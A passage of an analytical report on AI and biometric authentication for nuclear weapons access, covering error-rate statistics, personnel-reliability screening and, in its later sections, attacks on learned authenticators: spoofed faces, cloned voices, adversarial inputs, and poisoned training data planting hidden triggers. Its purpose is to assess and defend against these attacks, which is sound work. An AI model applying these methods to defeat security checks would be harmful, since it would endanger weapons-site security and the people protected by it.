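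The table does not prove that fingerprints work better than irises, because the tests used different people, sensors and databases. Two index fingers from one company's test did better than eight fingers from another's. In the one-iris results, tightening the threshold to reduce wrongly matched strangers from 1% to 0.1% made misses more than nine times as common. A site that enrolls a few hundred people would have a much easier search than any of these tests, but it would also need to let in far fewer than one stranger in 1,000.

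None of these figures applies to faces, voices or gaits. Gait recognition, Lin's example, would need its own trial, with the intended camera and people in their working clothes and boots. Face recognition is further along commercially. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, a study for the US government's Office of International Nuclear Security, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) note that companies already sell face-recognition systems that could control doors at nuclear facilities. They recommend testing such systems before purchase and during use, in varied lighting and weather, and keeping another way to authenticate people in case the system fails. They give no error rates for a nuclear site.

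Learning can also make an iris matcher more likely to confuse identical twins, whose iris patterns are commonly said to be unrelated. Daugman and colleagues found only a small correlation between twins' scores with his traditional method, but NIST reports that he later observed a much stronger correlation in at least some deep-learning systems. Such a system would be more likely to accept a technician's identical twin than a random stranger, and a false match rate measured on strangers would not show this.

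### What NIST requires of biometrics

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also set rules for logging in to government services. They show what a cautious public body expects of the same technology, though they don't cover weapons areas. The current version requires a biometric system to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. The previous requirement was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

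The system must reach this rate for every demographic group with a single fixed threshold. This is demanding because error rates can differ between groups. Quinn and colleagues found that one developer's algorithms had a false non-match rate twice as high for women as for men. The guidelines recommend, but do not require, an overall false non-match rate below 5%, so they are stricter about wrongly admitting people than about wrongly refusing them.

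NIST's guidelines allow biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the person carries, and they require that an alternative without biometrics always be available. One reason is that the false match rate covers only strangers who are not trying to imitate anyone. Another is that a face or an iris is not secret, since a camera can capture it without the owner's consent. The guidelines require facial systems to include a defense against fakes and recommend one for iris and fingerprint systems. They prohibit voice comparison. They list gait as a biometric trait but set no special conditions for it.

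A system must slow down after five failed attempts in a row, or ten if it has a good enough defense against fakes. It must disable biometric login after 50, or 100 with that defense. If the system falsely accepted strangers at the maximum permitted rate, a random stranger who made 50 attempts would have at most a 0.5% chance of success, 500 times the chance of opening a six-digit lock with ten guesses. The real chance would probably be lower, because the attempts would look much alike, but the comparison suggests that a biometric that meets the federal rules for logging in is much too weak to replace a coded lock.

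### Two-person posts and combined checks

Small error rates add up when a task needs several people. Suppose a post cannot operate until the system accepts two people, and the system wrongly refuses each of them 1% of the time. The probability that it accepts both is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so it blocks the pair 1.99% of the time.

Suppose there are 100 such posts and their errors are independent. On average, about two posts will be blocked. The chance that all 200 people get through is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one post is blocked is about 87%. To reduce the chance of any post being blocked to 1%, the system would have to refuse each person only about once in 20,000 attempts. The best two-eye algorithm in Quinn and colleagues' one-to-one test had a false rejection rate of 0.57%, which would still leave a 68% chance that at least one post was blocked.

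A second attempt would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first. Each person would then fail both attempts only once in 10,000 times, and the chance of a blocked post anywhere would fall to about 2%. Independence is realistic if the first failure was caused by a blink, but not if the person has a bad template, like the child whose comparisons failed 14 times out of 16. If a power fault or a bad software update affected many sites at once, the average could still be two blocked posts, but those failures might all happen on the same day. For planners who care about "always", that possibility matters more than the average.

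Requiring both a code and a biometric makes it harder for a stranger to get in. If the two checks are independent, the chance of passing both is the product of the separate chances. A stranger with ten guesses at a six-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it right. If he also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the biometric, his chance of passing both checks is 1 in a billion.

The second check can also refuse the right person. If certified staff forget or mistype the code 0.5% of the time and the biometric refuses them 1% of the time, the combined system will turn them away 1.5% of the time. Across the 100 two-person posts, an average of about three would be blocked instead of two, and the chance of at least one blocked post would rise to 95%.

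If either the code or the biometric were enough, certified staff would be refused only once in 20,000 attempts, exactly the rate that the 100 posts would need. But a stranger's chance of getting in would rise to about 1 in 9,000, slightly higher than with the biometric alone. An operator who accepts the code alone whenever the biometric refuses someone is in effect following this rule, even if the written policy requires both.

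The figure of one in a billion also depends heavily on the code and the biometric failing independently. A thief who already has the code faces only the 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the biometric. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) reports related errors in two iris programs that made the same 138,190 impostor comparisons. VeriEye wrongly accepted 85 and OpenIris accepted 97. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared false matches would be 0.06, but they shared three, about 50 times as many. The researchers concluded that the irises in those pairs really looked alike, and that screening out poor images would not have prevented the errors. A second iris program therefore adds less protection than multiplying the error rates would suggest, while a code has the advantage of being unrelated to an eye's appearance.

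### How much testing a claim needs

Biometric error rates have to be measured in trials, and demonstrating a lower rate takes many more of them. If the false acceptance rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent impostor trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be 5% or less. *np* must then be at least about 3, so they need about 3/*p* trials without an error.

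Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Longitudinal Performance of Iris Recognition in Children* used it for results with no errors. Testers can confirm NIST's 1 in 10,000 requirement with about 30,000 error-free trials. Confirming a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million, and confirming one below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. If one false acceptance occurs, the number of trials needed for one in a million rises to about 4.7 million. At one live impostor trial per minute, day and night, 3 million trials would take 5.7 years and 3 billion would take 5,700 years.

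Testers avoid this delay by comparing stored images with one another. A group of 3,000 people contains about 4.5 million different pairs, but each person appears in 2,999 of them. The comparisons are therefore not independent, and they support a claim of one in a million less strongly than their number suggests. One unusual template might match many strangers, and a test that included nobody with such a template would miss the problem.

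For example, suppose that one person in 3,000 has a template that wrongly matches 3% of strangers, and that everyone else's template is perfect. The average false match rate is then 1 in 100,000, ten times the claimed one in a million. If testers choose 3,000 people at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them has such a template. The testers would then find no false matches in 4.5 million comparisons, and would wrongly conclude from the rule of three that the claim was proven.

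Real errors cluster in this way. *Longitudinal Performance of Iris Recognition in Children* recorded six false rejections in 30,535 genuine comparisons, and four of the 230 children accounted for all six. For genuine comparisons of single eyes, Quinn and colleagues found that the results of two comparisons sharing an enrollment image had an average correlation of 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always agree. Treating all comparisons as independent made the variance, a measure of uncertainty, look two or three times smaller than it was. If the same factor applied to impostor comparisons, a test with 3 million of them would give as much information as 1 to 1.5 million independent ones.

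There is no agreed way to correct for this. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies login products using its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which includes bootstrapping, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from the test results to see how much the error rate varies. Quinn and colleagues say bootstrapping cannot handle every pattern of related comparisons, though changing how the samples are drawn may correct for one or two patterns. They prefer to estimate the correlations directly. Both approaches can give a more realistic margin of error, but neither can make up for the people missing from the test.

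Mistakes in the records also limit how accurately a test can measure error rates. In the NIST test, all 46 algorithms failed to match the same 257 two-eye pairs that the records attributed to the same person. Quinn and colleagues inspected photographs of the faces and found that 221 of the pairs clearly came from different people, so the algorithms were right not to match them. At a claimed error rate of one in a million, even a few clerical errors can outnumber the software's real errors, so testers have to check people's identities as carefully as the software's results.

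Testers can completely remove the overlap between comparisons only by using each person in just one comparison. They would then need 6 million people to support a claim of one in a million. A national identity program could conceivably supply that many, but the number far exceeds the staff of any weapons site. A claim of one in a billion would require 6 billion people, most of the world's population.

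## Screening and monitoring the people who hold access

Even an authenticator that never confused two people would admit a certified technician who had decided to sabotage a weapon, because it would identify him correctly and the records would show that he was authorized to enter. Security specialists call this the insider threat. Baweja and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory cite an earlier finding that insiders carried out or helped with virtually every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known. The finding does not cover sabotage or unauthorized launch, but insiders attempting either would also already have access and would often know the site's security in detail.

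The two-person rule makes it harder for one insider to act alone. The other main defense is to identify people who should not be given access or should no longer have it.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, sorts nuclear posts into two classes. Critical positions are mostly for people who have both access and technical knowledge, such as missile crews, bomber pilots and the teams that handle PALs. Controlled positions are mostly for people who have access but not the technical knowledge, such as crane operators and many guards. Clerks and cooks without access need no certification.

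Before certifying someone, an official reviews their background investigation and personnel file, receives a medical assessment of them, and interviews them in person. If the investigation is unfinished, the official can sometimes grant interim certification. Two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team.

The manual lists nine areas of concern: personal conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. Most leave room for discretion. A debt counts for less, for example, if the person lost a job and is making an honest effort to repay. Some findings lead to automatic removal, including drug trafficking, any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks, and loss of a security clearance. Removal is also automatic if the certifying official loses confidence in someone, although that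 is itself a matter of judgment.

Only the certifying official can suspend a member. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. For permanent removal, called decertification, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a second official reviews the case. The Department of Energy runs a similar program, the Human Reliability Program, at the sites where contractors build and dismantle weapons.

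The program evaluates its members continuously because problems such as gambling debts can develop after the initial check. Certifying officials must observe members often, and members must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Members also agree to let officials examine their medical, mental health, police, employment and credit records. All of them are subject to drug tests. Some people in command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations (ClearanceJobs, 2025).

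These sources produce new information whenever something happens in a member's life, and most of it has no bearing on whether that person would harm a weapon. In the same week, they might report one member's late credit-card payment, another's new prescription and a third's speeding fine. The manual makes commanders accountable for the program, and they also have units to run. Lin's proposed flagging system is meant to reduce this burden.

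### From records to a flag

A screening model would first collect the records and match them to the right people. A mistake at this stage could attach a stranger's arrest to a technician's file. The model would then convert the records into measures it can compare, such as the number of missed loan payments in the past year.

An AI system could score a person's file in two ways. A classifier, trained on the files of people whose later conduct is known, measures how closely a new file resembles those of people who caused trouble. An anomaly detector doesn't need such examples, because it compares a person's current behavior with their usual pattern.

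Suppose a technician enters a storage area 20 times in an average month, with a standard deviation of 3. One month she enters 32 times, which is four standard deviations above her average. A system with a threshold of three standard deviations would flag her, though she may have been covering for a sick colleague. The detector measures how unusual the month was but not the reason for it, and it would miss an insider who was careful to keep to 20 entries.

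Baweja and colleagues list other innocent reasons why someone might be flagged, including cultural differences, neurodivergent behavior and medical conditions that resemble intoxication. They also point out that sensors detect only observable behavior, and that a supervisor who knows someone well may notice things the sensors miss.

The software then passes the case to a human reviewer. The laboratory's researchers want each alert to identify the behavior that triggered it and to separate what the system observed from what the algorithm inferred. The reviewer can check a statement like "32 entries in March" but not one like "risk score 0.87."

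They consider it much easier to test software that finds specific issues than software that scores a person's overall trustworthiness. A tester can check whether a file contains an arrest, but there is no comparable right answer about character. They warn that performance may be a "potentially insurmountable" obstacle for trustworthiness systems. Lin makes a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describing tasks such as determining intent as inherently risky for AI.

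Baweja and colleagues conclude that AI should not predict insider threats and should only supply information to professional evaluators. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a model that ranks 10,000 people by risk and sends the top 200 to reviewers is also making a prediction about each person. The advice is easier to follow with a tool that reports specific events, such as an arrest or an unexplained entry at night.

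### The laboratory's checklist for access control

The study also covers access control and patrolling, which includes face recognition, software that looks for prohibited items in X-ray images, and patrol robots. The X-ray software is the most relevant to insiders, since it could detect a prohibited item carried by a correctly identified technician. Most of the examples come from outside the nuclear field. The US Transportation Security Administration is exploring AI for luggage screening, and New York ended a trial of a subway patrol robot in 2024.

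For these systems, Baweja and colleagues offer a checklist based on NIST's principles for managing the risks of AI:

| Concern | What the checklist recommends |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Continuous human oversight, with staff able to intervene immediately |
| Fairness | Regular tests across demographic groups, and suspension of the system if its performance differs between them |
| Privacy | Surveillance limited to areas and information relevant to security, with notice to the people affected |
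| Security | Several overlapping controls, and test attacks by qualified outsiders |
| Explanation | Detailed logs that allow staff to reconstruct each decision |
| Physical safety | Barriers, limits on movement and emergency shutdown |
| Performance | Tests in different weather and lighting, and under various kinds of failure |

The checklist sets no numerical standards, so a site could complete it and still install a camera that admits one stranger in 1,000. Under the fairness item, a site may have to suspend the system at short notice, so it needs enough trained guards to run the backup.

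The researchers' general advice is that AI should support, never replace, human decisions about insider threats. But they say access control systems often work with little human intervention in the immediate decision, and a door that unlocks automatically after a match replaces the guard's decision. Logs would help investigators afterwards, but by then the insider might already have reached the weapon. Staff who can intervene immediately might stop him if they have some reason to suspect someone the system has just accepted. Unannounced tests, which the researchers also recommend, seem particularly useful here because insiders know the normal routine.

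### Ten risks among 10,000 people

Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 members are real risks. A model flags 90% of the real risks and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would then flag 9 real risks and about 200 reliable people, so only about 4% of the people it flags would be real risks.

In general, if *r* is the proportion of people who are real risks, *d* the proportion of real risks that the model flags, and *f* the proportion of reliable people it flags:

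Share of flags that are right = *d* × *r* ÷ (*d* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

The result is low because *r*, known as the base rate, is tiny. A low base rate has this effect even when the model is good. If the 10,000 people included only one real risk, fewer than 1 in 200 flags would be right. For half the flags to be right in the original example, the model would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,100 reliable people while still catching nine of the ten risks.

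Accuracy alone can be misleading. The model in the example classifies 98% of people correctly, but a model that never flagged anybody would classify 99.9% correctly. Baweja and colleagues mention an experiment in which an algorithm detected anomalies in a simulated research reactor with 99% accuracy, but warn that models with such high rates can fail when real insiders are so rare. In the same group of people as the example, if a model flagged 99% of the real risks and only 1% of the reliable people, about 9% of its flags would be right.

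The model still saves reviewers a lot of reading. To expect to find nine of the ten real risks, they would have to read about 9,000 files picked at random, compared with 209 flagged by the model. But 22 out of every 23 flagged files will belong to reliable people, and reviewers who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully. They may also make the opposite mistake and trust the model too much.

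A flag raises the probability that a person is a real risk from 0.1% to about 4%. Someone should review the file at that level, but it is a weak reason to suspend the person from duty. If certifying officials suspended everyone flagged as a precaution during the review, they would remove 200 reliable people, 2% of the workforce. A small unit could then have too few certified people to carry out an authorized order.

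The example also assumes that the model runs only once. If it ran every month, and each reliable person had a fresh 2% chance of a false flag each time, it would flag about 21% of them at least once in a year, or more than 2,000 people. This would create far more work for reviewers. If the errors instead came from lasting features of people's records, the model would flag the same 200 people every month, concentrating the harm on a small group who may never learn what is wrong with their files.

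### Evidence from continuous vetting

The US government already monitors its workforce this way on a large scale. Under continuous vetting, automated record checks raise alerts about people who have already passed a background investigation. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the government ended periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and had enrolled 78% of its vetted workforce in continuous vetting. The council had already reported full enrollment for people in national security positions, according to *Federal Workforce* (2025) by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

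Members of the PRP need clearance eligibility, so they are probably among those enrolled. The program's manual still requires a reinvestigation every five years, which suggests that either the program is one of the exceptions or the manual is out of date.

The published figures do not distinguish alerts generated by learned models from those generated by simple record matches, so they are better evidence of the workload than of AI's accuracy. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. The department classed 92% of them as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or roughly 10,000 alerts, as high. A high-risk label does not mean that anyone has confirmed wrongdoing.

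Serious alerts can require further investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reported 27,000 such cases pending at the end of June 2026, up from 9,000 three months earlier. The council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

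*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article published on a job board for people with clearances, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a program with 10,000 members would receive about 450 alerts a year. If only ten members were real risks, most of the alerts would concern people with ordinary troubles, even though each alert was worth following up.

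Alerts can also harm people's careers before anyone has resolved them. Jamison reports that a representative of the defense contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that open alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. The agency that runs the service also had trouble reaching some of the people involved. A technician whose alert stayed open could miss a posting even though no one had judged him unreliable.

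### Too few real cases

The example with 10,000 people assumed a 90% detection rate. Testers would have to measure that rate, and there are very few known insiders to test a model on. If a model caught 9 out of 10 real cases in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would be about 55% to almost 100%. To show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 90%, the model would have to catch about 29 real cases without a miss.

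Baweja and colleagues say that this shortage forces developers to use substitute measures, which may not carry over to real insiders. Actors can play saboteurs, for example, but a model that catches them may only have learned how people act when told to behave suspiciously.

Past decertifications could also be used as training data in place of acts of sabotage, because they are probably far more numerous. But a model trained on them would predict whom officials removed rather than who was dangerous. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people were equally reliable, but officials had decertified 20 people from one group and 40 from the other. The model could learn to give the second group higher risk scores. Reviewers would then examine that group more closely and find more problems in it, and their decisions would enter the next set of training data. Someone with access to that data could also corrupt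 it deliberately.

Missing information can also distort the scores. The laboratory's researchers warn that records may be more complete for some groups than for others. Someone who has seen a military psychologist for a year has a longer record than someone with the same symptoms who has avoided treatment, so a model could rate the first person as the greater risk.

### Effects on self-reporting

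Much of what certifying officials need to know is not in any database until somebody reports it, and PRP members already have reasons to keep quiet. The Department of Defense manual requires at least suspension after any alcohol-related incident or suspected suicidal behavior. If a member seeks treatment after a trauma, the medical authority must give the certifying official any diagnosis that may affect reliability, but not the event behind it. *P.T.S.D*, a commentary for Air Force reservists from the 445th Airlift Wing, states that many airmen can keep working during treatment, but that a provider may recommend suspension for those with personnel-reliability duties.

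Pilots face a similar choice, because a medical problem can ground them. In a study of 5,170 American and Canadian pilots, cited by the Air Force's Wilford Hall Ambulatory Surgical Center, 56% said they had avoided health care for fear of losing their flying status. A survey of 264 US military pilots, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that they avoided care or withheld health information more often than civilian pilots did. These studies make it very plausible that people in the PRP conceal problems too, but they did not cover its members, and they do not show whether automated monitoring makes people hide more.

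The software could make members more or less likely to report a problem, depending on what the problem is. A member who knows that it will find a debt or an arrest has little to gain from hiding it, and the manual counts early honesty in a person's favor, so it makes sense to report it first. Depression or heavy drinking at home may leave no record unless the person asks for help. If members believe that a medical appointment will raise their score, some will not make one. The program could then learn more about their finances but less about their health.

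Monitoring could also discourage people from reporting concerns about colleagues. A supervisor who worries about a technician may prefer a quiet conversation to an entry that will affect the technician's score for years. Officials could keep treatment records out of the model altogether. They would give up some information, but the model would no longer give anyone a reason to avoid a doctor.

### What flags add to existing screening

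Supporters can respond that a flag only starts a human review. This answers the objection about false flags if people keep their duties while they wait and reviewers have time to read the files properly. The contractors' complaints and the growing backlog suggest that neither condition is easy to maintain. The PRP also gives certifying officials wide discretion to suspend people, and an official who wrongly ignored a flag would face much harder questions than one who suspended a reliable technician for three months.

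Supporters can also point out that the present system misses cases. Supervisors know only some of their staff well, and staff already hide things from them. The Performance Accountability Council states that continuous vetting still produces useful information that neither the employees nor anyone else had reported. This is the best available evidence for automated checks, although it does not show that any alert prevented an attack.

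A fair comparison would therefore count only the risks that the model finds and existing screening misses. Suppose supervisors, colleagues and routine checks already identify 6 of the 10 real risks. If the model catches 90% of the remaining 4, it finds three or four more people, while still producing the same 200 false flags. If it relies on the same records that revealed the first six, it may find nobody new, because the other four could have records that look clean.

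## Spoofing and other attacks on the authenticator

Screening is meant to find certified people who might misuse their access, while an authenticator has to keep out everyone else, including people trying to deceive it. Most published error rates come from comparing people who were not trying to impersonate anyone. A foreign intelligence service could prepare for months and attack the camera, the model, the stored templates or the computer that opens the gate.

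### Where an attack can enter

Spoofing means deceiving an authenticator with a fake, copied or manipulated trait. The most familiar kind is the presentation attack, in which the attacker shows a fake to the sensor. The table compares presentation attacks with five other ways to defeat a learned authenticator.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What success looks like | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
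| Fake trait shown to the sensor | A convincing copy of an enrolled person's trait | The system admits the attacker as that person | Liveness detection, a guard at the sensor |
| False data fed in behind the sensor | Access to the equipment between sensor and matcher | The matcher scores false data as if the sensor had just captured it | Sealed equipment, sensors that authenticate their data |
| Input crafted to mislead the model | Knowledge of the model, or a similar one to practice on | A slightly altered sample gets a passing score | Training on such samples, limits on attempts |
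| Tampered training data or a hidden trigger | Influence over the data or the supplier | The model passes its tests but accepts anyone who displays the trigger | Control of data and suppliers, a second model from another source |
| Theft of templates | A copy of the enrollment database | The attacker learns who has access and may be able to make better fakes | Encryption, separate storage of names |
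| Compromise of the host computer | A software flaw, a stolen password or a corrupted part | The gate opens, or stays shut, whatever the match score | Isolation, verified software, independent logs |

An outsider can try a mask at the gate, but tampering with the training data usually requires a job at the supplier or access to its computers. Tampering could also do more damage, because a hidden trigger planted this way could work at every site that uses the same model, while a mask gets only one person through one gate.

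### Random strangers and chosen impostors

The false match rate is measured on random strangers, but a state can choose whom to send. The US Department of Homeland Security measured part of the difference between random and chosen impostors in a test program called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes the face-matching test, in which 1,632 volunteers took selfies on three models of phone and software from 16 companies compared the selfies with identity documents.

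Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable false match rates for demographically similar impostors. The median system falsely matched these impostors about 11 times as often as randomly selected ones. Shufti reported an overall rate below 1 in 10,000, but 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between similar people, which is 1 in 5,000. Paravision reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million impostor comparisons, and it was the only company to meet all the department's goals and stay below 1 in 10,000 for similar people.

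A state could look for a much closer match than these tests did. Suppose it has 5,000 suitable people, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a particular technician. The chance that at least one of them matches is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If they all resembled the technician demographically and this raised each person's chance elevenfold, the chance of at least one match would be more than 99%. The state would still have to find out which person matched and get them past the guards. But the site's managers would learn very little about this danger from the average false-match rate, even if testers had measured it correctly.

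### How liveness detection works

Liveness detection checks whether a sample comes from a living person at the sensor. A passive system analyzes the image the camera already takes, while an active one requires an action, such as turning the head. Engle, who co-founded a company that sells identity software, warns in *How to harden biometric authentication with presentation attack detection* that checks on eye and head movements may stop a printed photograph but often have trouble detecting more advanced fakes.

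An international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates for liveness detection:

Attacks accepted (APCER) = attacks that the system classifies as genuine ÷ all attacks of the same type

Genuine users refused (BPCER) = genuine attempts that the system classifies as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts

*Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), which tests a method for detecting fake irises, measures the share of attacks accepted for each type of fake. An overall rate can hide a weakness to one type. Suppose testers try 900 printed photographs and 100 masks, and the system stops every photograph but accepts 50 of the masks. It has accepted only 5% of all attacks, but an attacker with a mask would succeed half the time.

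Researchers often average the two error rates, although the standard has deprecated this since 2017. A system that accepts 4% of attacks and never refuses a genuine user has the same 2% average as one that stops every attack and refuses 4% of genuine users, but the second would be much safer for a weapons area. *FD-MAD* (2026), a paper on detecting face images that blend two people, more usefully reports the share of genuine images the software rejects when the share of attacks it accepts is fixed, for example at 1%.

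### Test results for faces

Homeland Security also tested liveness detection, with six active and 12 passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the active systems and only one of the passive ones met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks. Three systems show how different the results can be:

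| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| PAD-A 2 (company not named) | Active | 0% | About 6% |

Wrongful refusals at this rate would cause trouble at a two-person post. Idemia's liveness check would wrongly refuse at least one member of 9.4% of certified pairs on the first attempt, not counting refusals by the matcher. A check that wrongly refused 0.5% of people would affect about 1% of pairs. Idemia's check also took an average of 23 seconds per person.

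A perfect score on a spoofing test applies only to the fakes used in it. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports Idemia's announcement that its liveness detection caught every spoof in an earlier Homeland Security demonstration. In the newer test, the company's active system accepted 3.3% of attacks. The fakes or the product may have changed between the two tests. The number of attempts also matters because, by the rule of three, a system that stops 100 attacks out of 100 could still have a true acceptance rate of about 3%.

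Companies can also choose which results to announce. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the company Aware says that its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B and that its passive system blocked every attack in class C. A buyer would need one system's results for all three classes.

Spoofing detectors have average errors of a few percent in academic tests. The method in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) had a mean error of 3.74%, the lowest of those compared, when trained on some collections of faces and tested on another. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) used 22,033 video frames covering distances from 1 to 100 meters. The best of its four models had an average error of 2.01%, and none mistook a standalone fake for a live person. Most false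 alarms came from genuine people at a distance, so a camera watching people approach a weapons area might raise more false alarms than one at the gate.

A weapons site could do better than these figures because it can control the lighting and buy sensors that measure depth or heat. Homeland Security ran its tests on consumer phones, and NIST (2023) had earlier tested only software that works on ordinary two-dimensional images. But a state could spend months on a fake of one technician's face, while certification laboratories, according to Engle, spend about eight hours on each simple type of fake and two to four days on each sophisticated one.

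### Synthetic voices

Voice is a poor choice of authenticator for controlling access to nuclear weapons, and NIST's rules for government logins already prohibit it. But leaders and commanders speak to each other by telephone and radio, and people treat a familiar voice as evidence of who is speaking. King (2026) writes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that synthetic speech improved steadily for decades and has recently become natural enough to deceive listeners and automated systems. Many current programs can imitate a new speaker from a small sample of speech without further training.

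Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how well a speaker-verification model resists cloned voices. They trained three freely available cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They had set the model's threshold to accept only 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors, but the model accepted 43.1% of the fakes from RVC, 56.2% from GPT-SoVITS and 82.7% from Bert-VITS2.

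The abstract refers to commercial systems, but the researchers trained the model in this experiment themselves. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that they also tested mainly digital recordings. Playing a fake through a loudspeaker or a telephone line could change the result. The survey also describes an attack that generated a voice from a single picture of a face and had high success rates against WeChat and Microsoft Azure.

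A separate detector can look for signs that speech is synthetic. The best one that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% when the fakes came from the same programs as its training data. With eight other speech generators the rate rose to 24.84%, so it misjudged about one recording in four. That test used only 326 recordings, but the difficulty is well known. The system in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) had an error cost of 0.0375 on recordings from its training collection and 0.40 on a different collection.

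Noise is easier to deal with than an unfamiliar speech generator. It raised the error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.83% to 16.24%, but adding noise to the training data brought this down to 2.55%. A military user can prepare for radio noise, but an enemy may use a speech generator that nobody else has seen. King describes new generators as a fundamental problem for detection, and adds that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

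People also accept fake voices and reject real ones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 players of an online game judged whether recordings were real. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 study, but only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. The researchers' own detector was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only 83.7% of the time on fakes from one common family of generators. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech.

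The players did not know the speakers, so a president's longtime aide might do better. Even so, the growing distrust of genuine recordings is worrying for nuclear command. An officer who wrongly doubts the President's voice could delay an authorized order, which is a failure of "always".

Video gives a detector more to check because a fake's sound and picture may not match, but it can also make the fake more persuasive to people on a call. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 case in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. They also cite a review of 56 studies of several kinds of fake media, in which people's overall accuracy at telling real from fake was only 55.5%.

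### How much a cloned voice matters when orders need a code

A cloned voice alone could not launch a US missile, because officials and launch crews check codes. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, a study of the US land-based missile force, writes that the President's code reportedly exists only in physical form. An enemy who imitated the President perfectly and broke into military computers might therefore still not have the code.

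A president's voice matters more when the card that carries his code is missing or stolen. If he called without it during a crisis, officials would have to decide whether to trust his voice, and an impostor could call and claim to have lost the card. If a thief had the card, a cloned voice could remove the officials' last reason for doubt.

Fake voices could also deceive the real President. A call that imitates a general's voice and falsely reports incoming missiles might persuade the President to send a valid order, which would pass every authentication check. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, similarly warns that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough if AI makes the information people rely on less trustworthy.

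Spoofing may be a greater risk in routine communications, which may have weaker checks than a launch order. A guard might receive a call from someone who sounds like his commander and asks him to admit a visitor. He can require a code or call the commander back on a known number, neither of which depends on his ability to recognize a fake voice.

### False data, crafted inputs and hidden triggers

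Liveness detection relies on the sample having come from the sensor. If attackers can feed in data behind the camera, they may be able to use a genuine recording of a certified technician, which would show no trace of a mask. To prevent this, the camera can add an authentication code to each image, like those that protect launch orders. To stop attackers from replaying an old image with its valid code, the matcher can send the camera a new random number each time and require the code to cover it.

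This does not protect against crafted inputs, which may reach the sensor in the normal way. A crafted input, also called an adversarial example, contains small, calculated changes that cause the model to make a mistake. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) included such attacks for the first time in a series of public competitions on voice spoofing. The attacks in the competition seriously weakened the organizers' baseline systems, but the entrants' systems did much better. Crafted inputs were still among the hardest fakes to distinguish from genuine speech for the system in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026).

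Contributors developed the competition's attacks using substitute detectors. Keeping a site's model secret may therefore give only limited protection, because an attacker can practice on a similar one. Limiting failed attempts is more useful because it restricts what the attacker can learn from the real system.

Someone who tampers with the training data could plant a hidden trigger in the model. The model would recognize people normally unless an image contained a pattern the attacker had chosen. Testers could run three million comparisons without an error and miss the trigger because none of their images contained it. Shaw and colleagues mention that large language models can create new pathways for data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of data a model relies on. The likelihood that such an attack would succeed against a recognition model at a weapons site is unknown.

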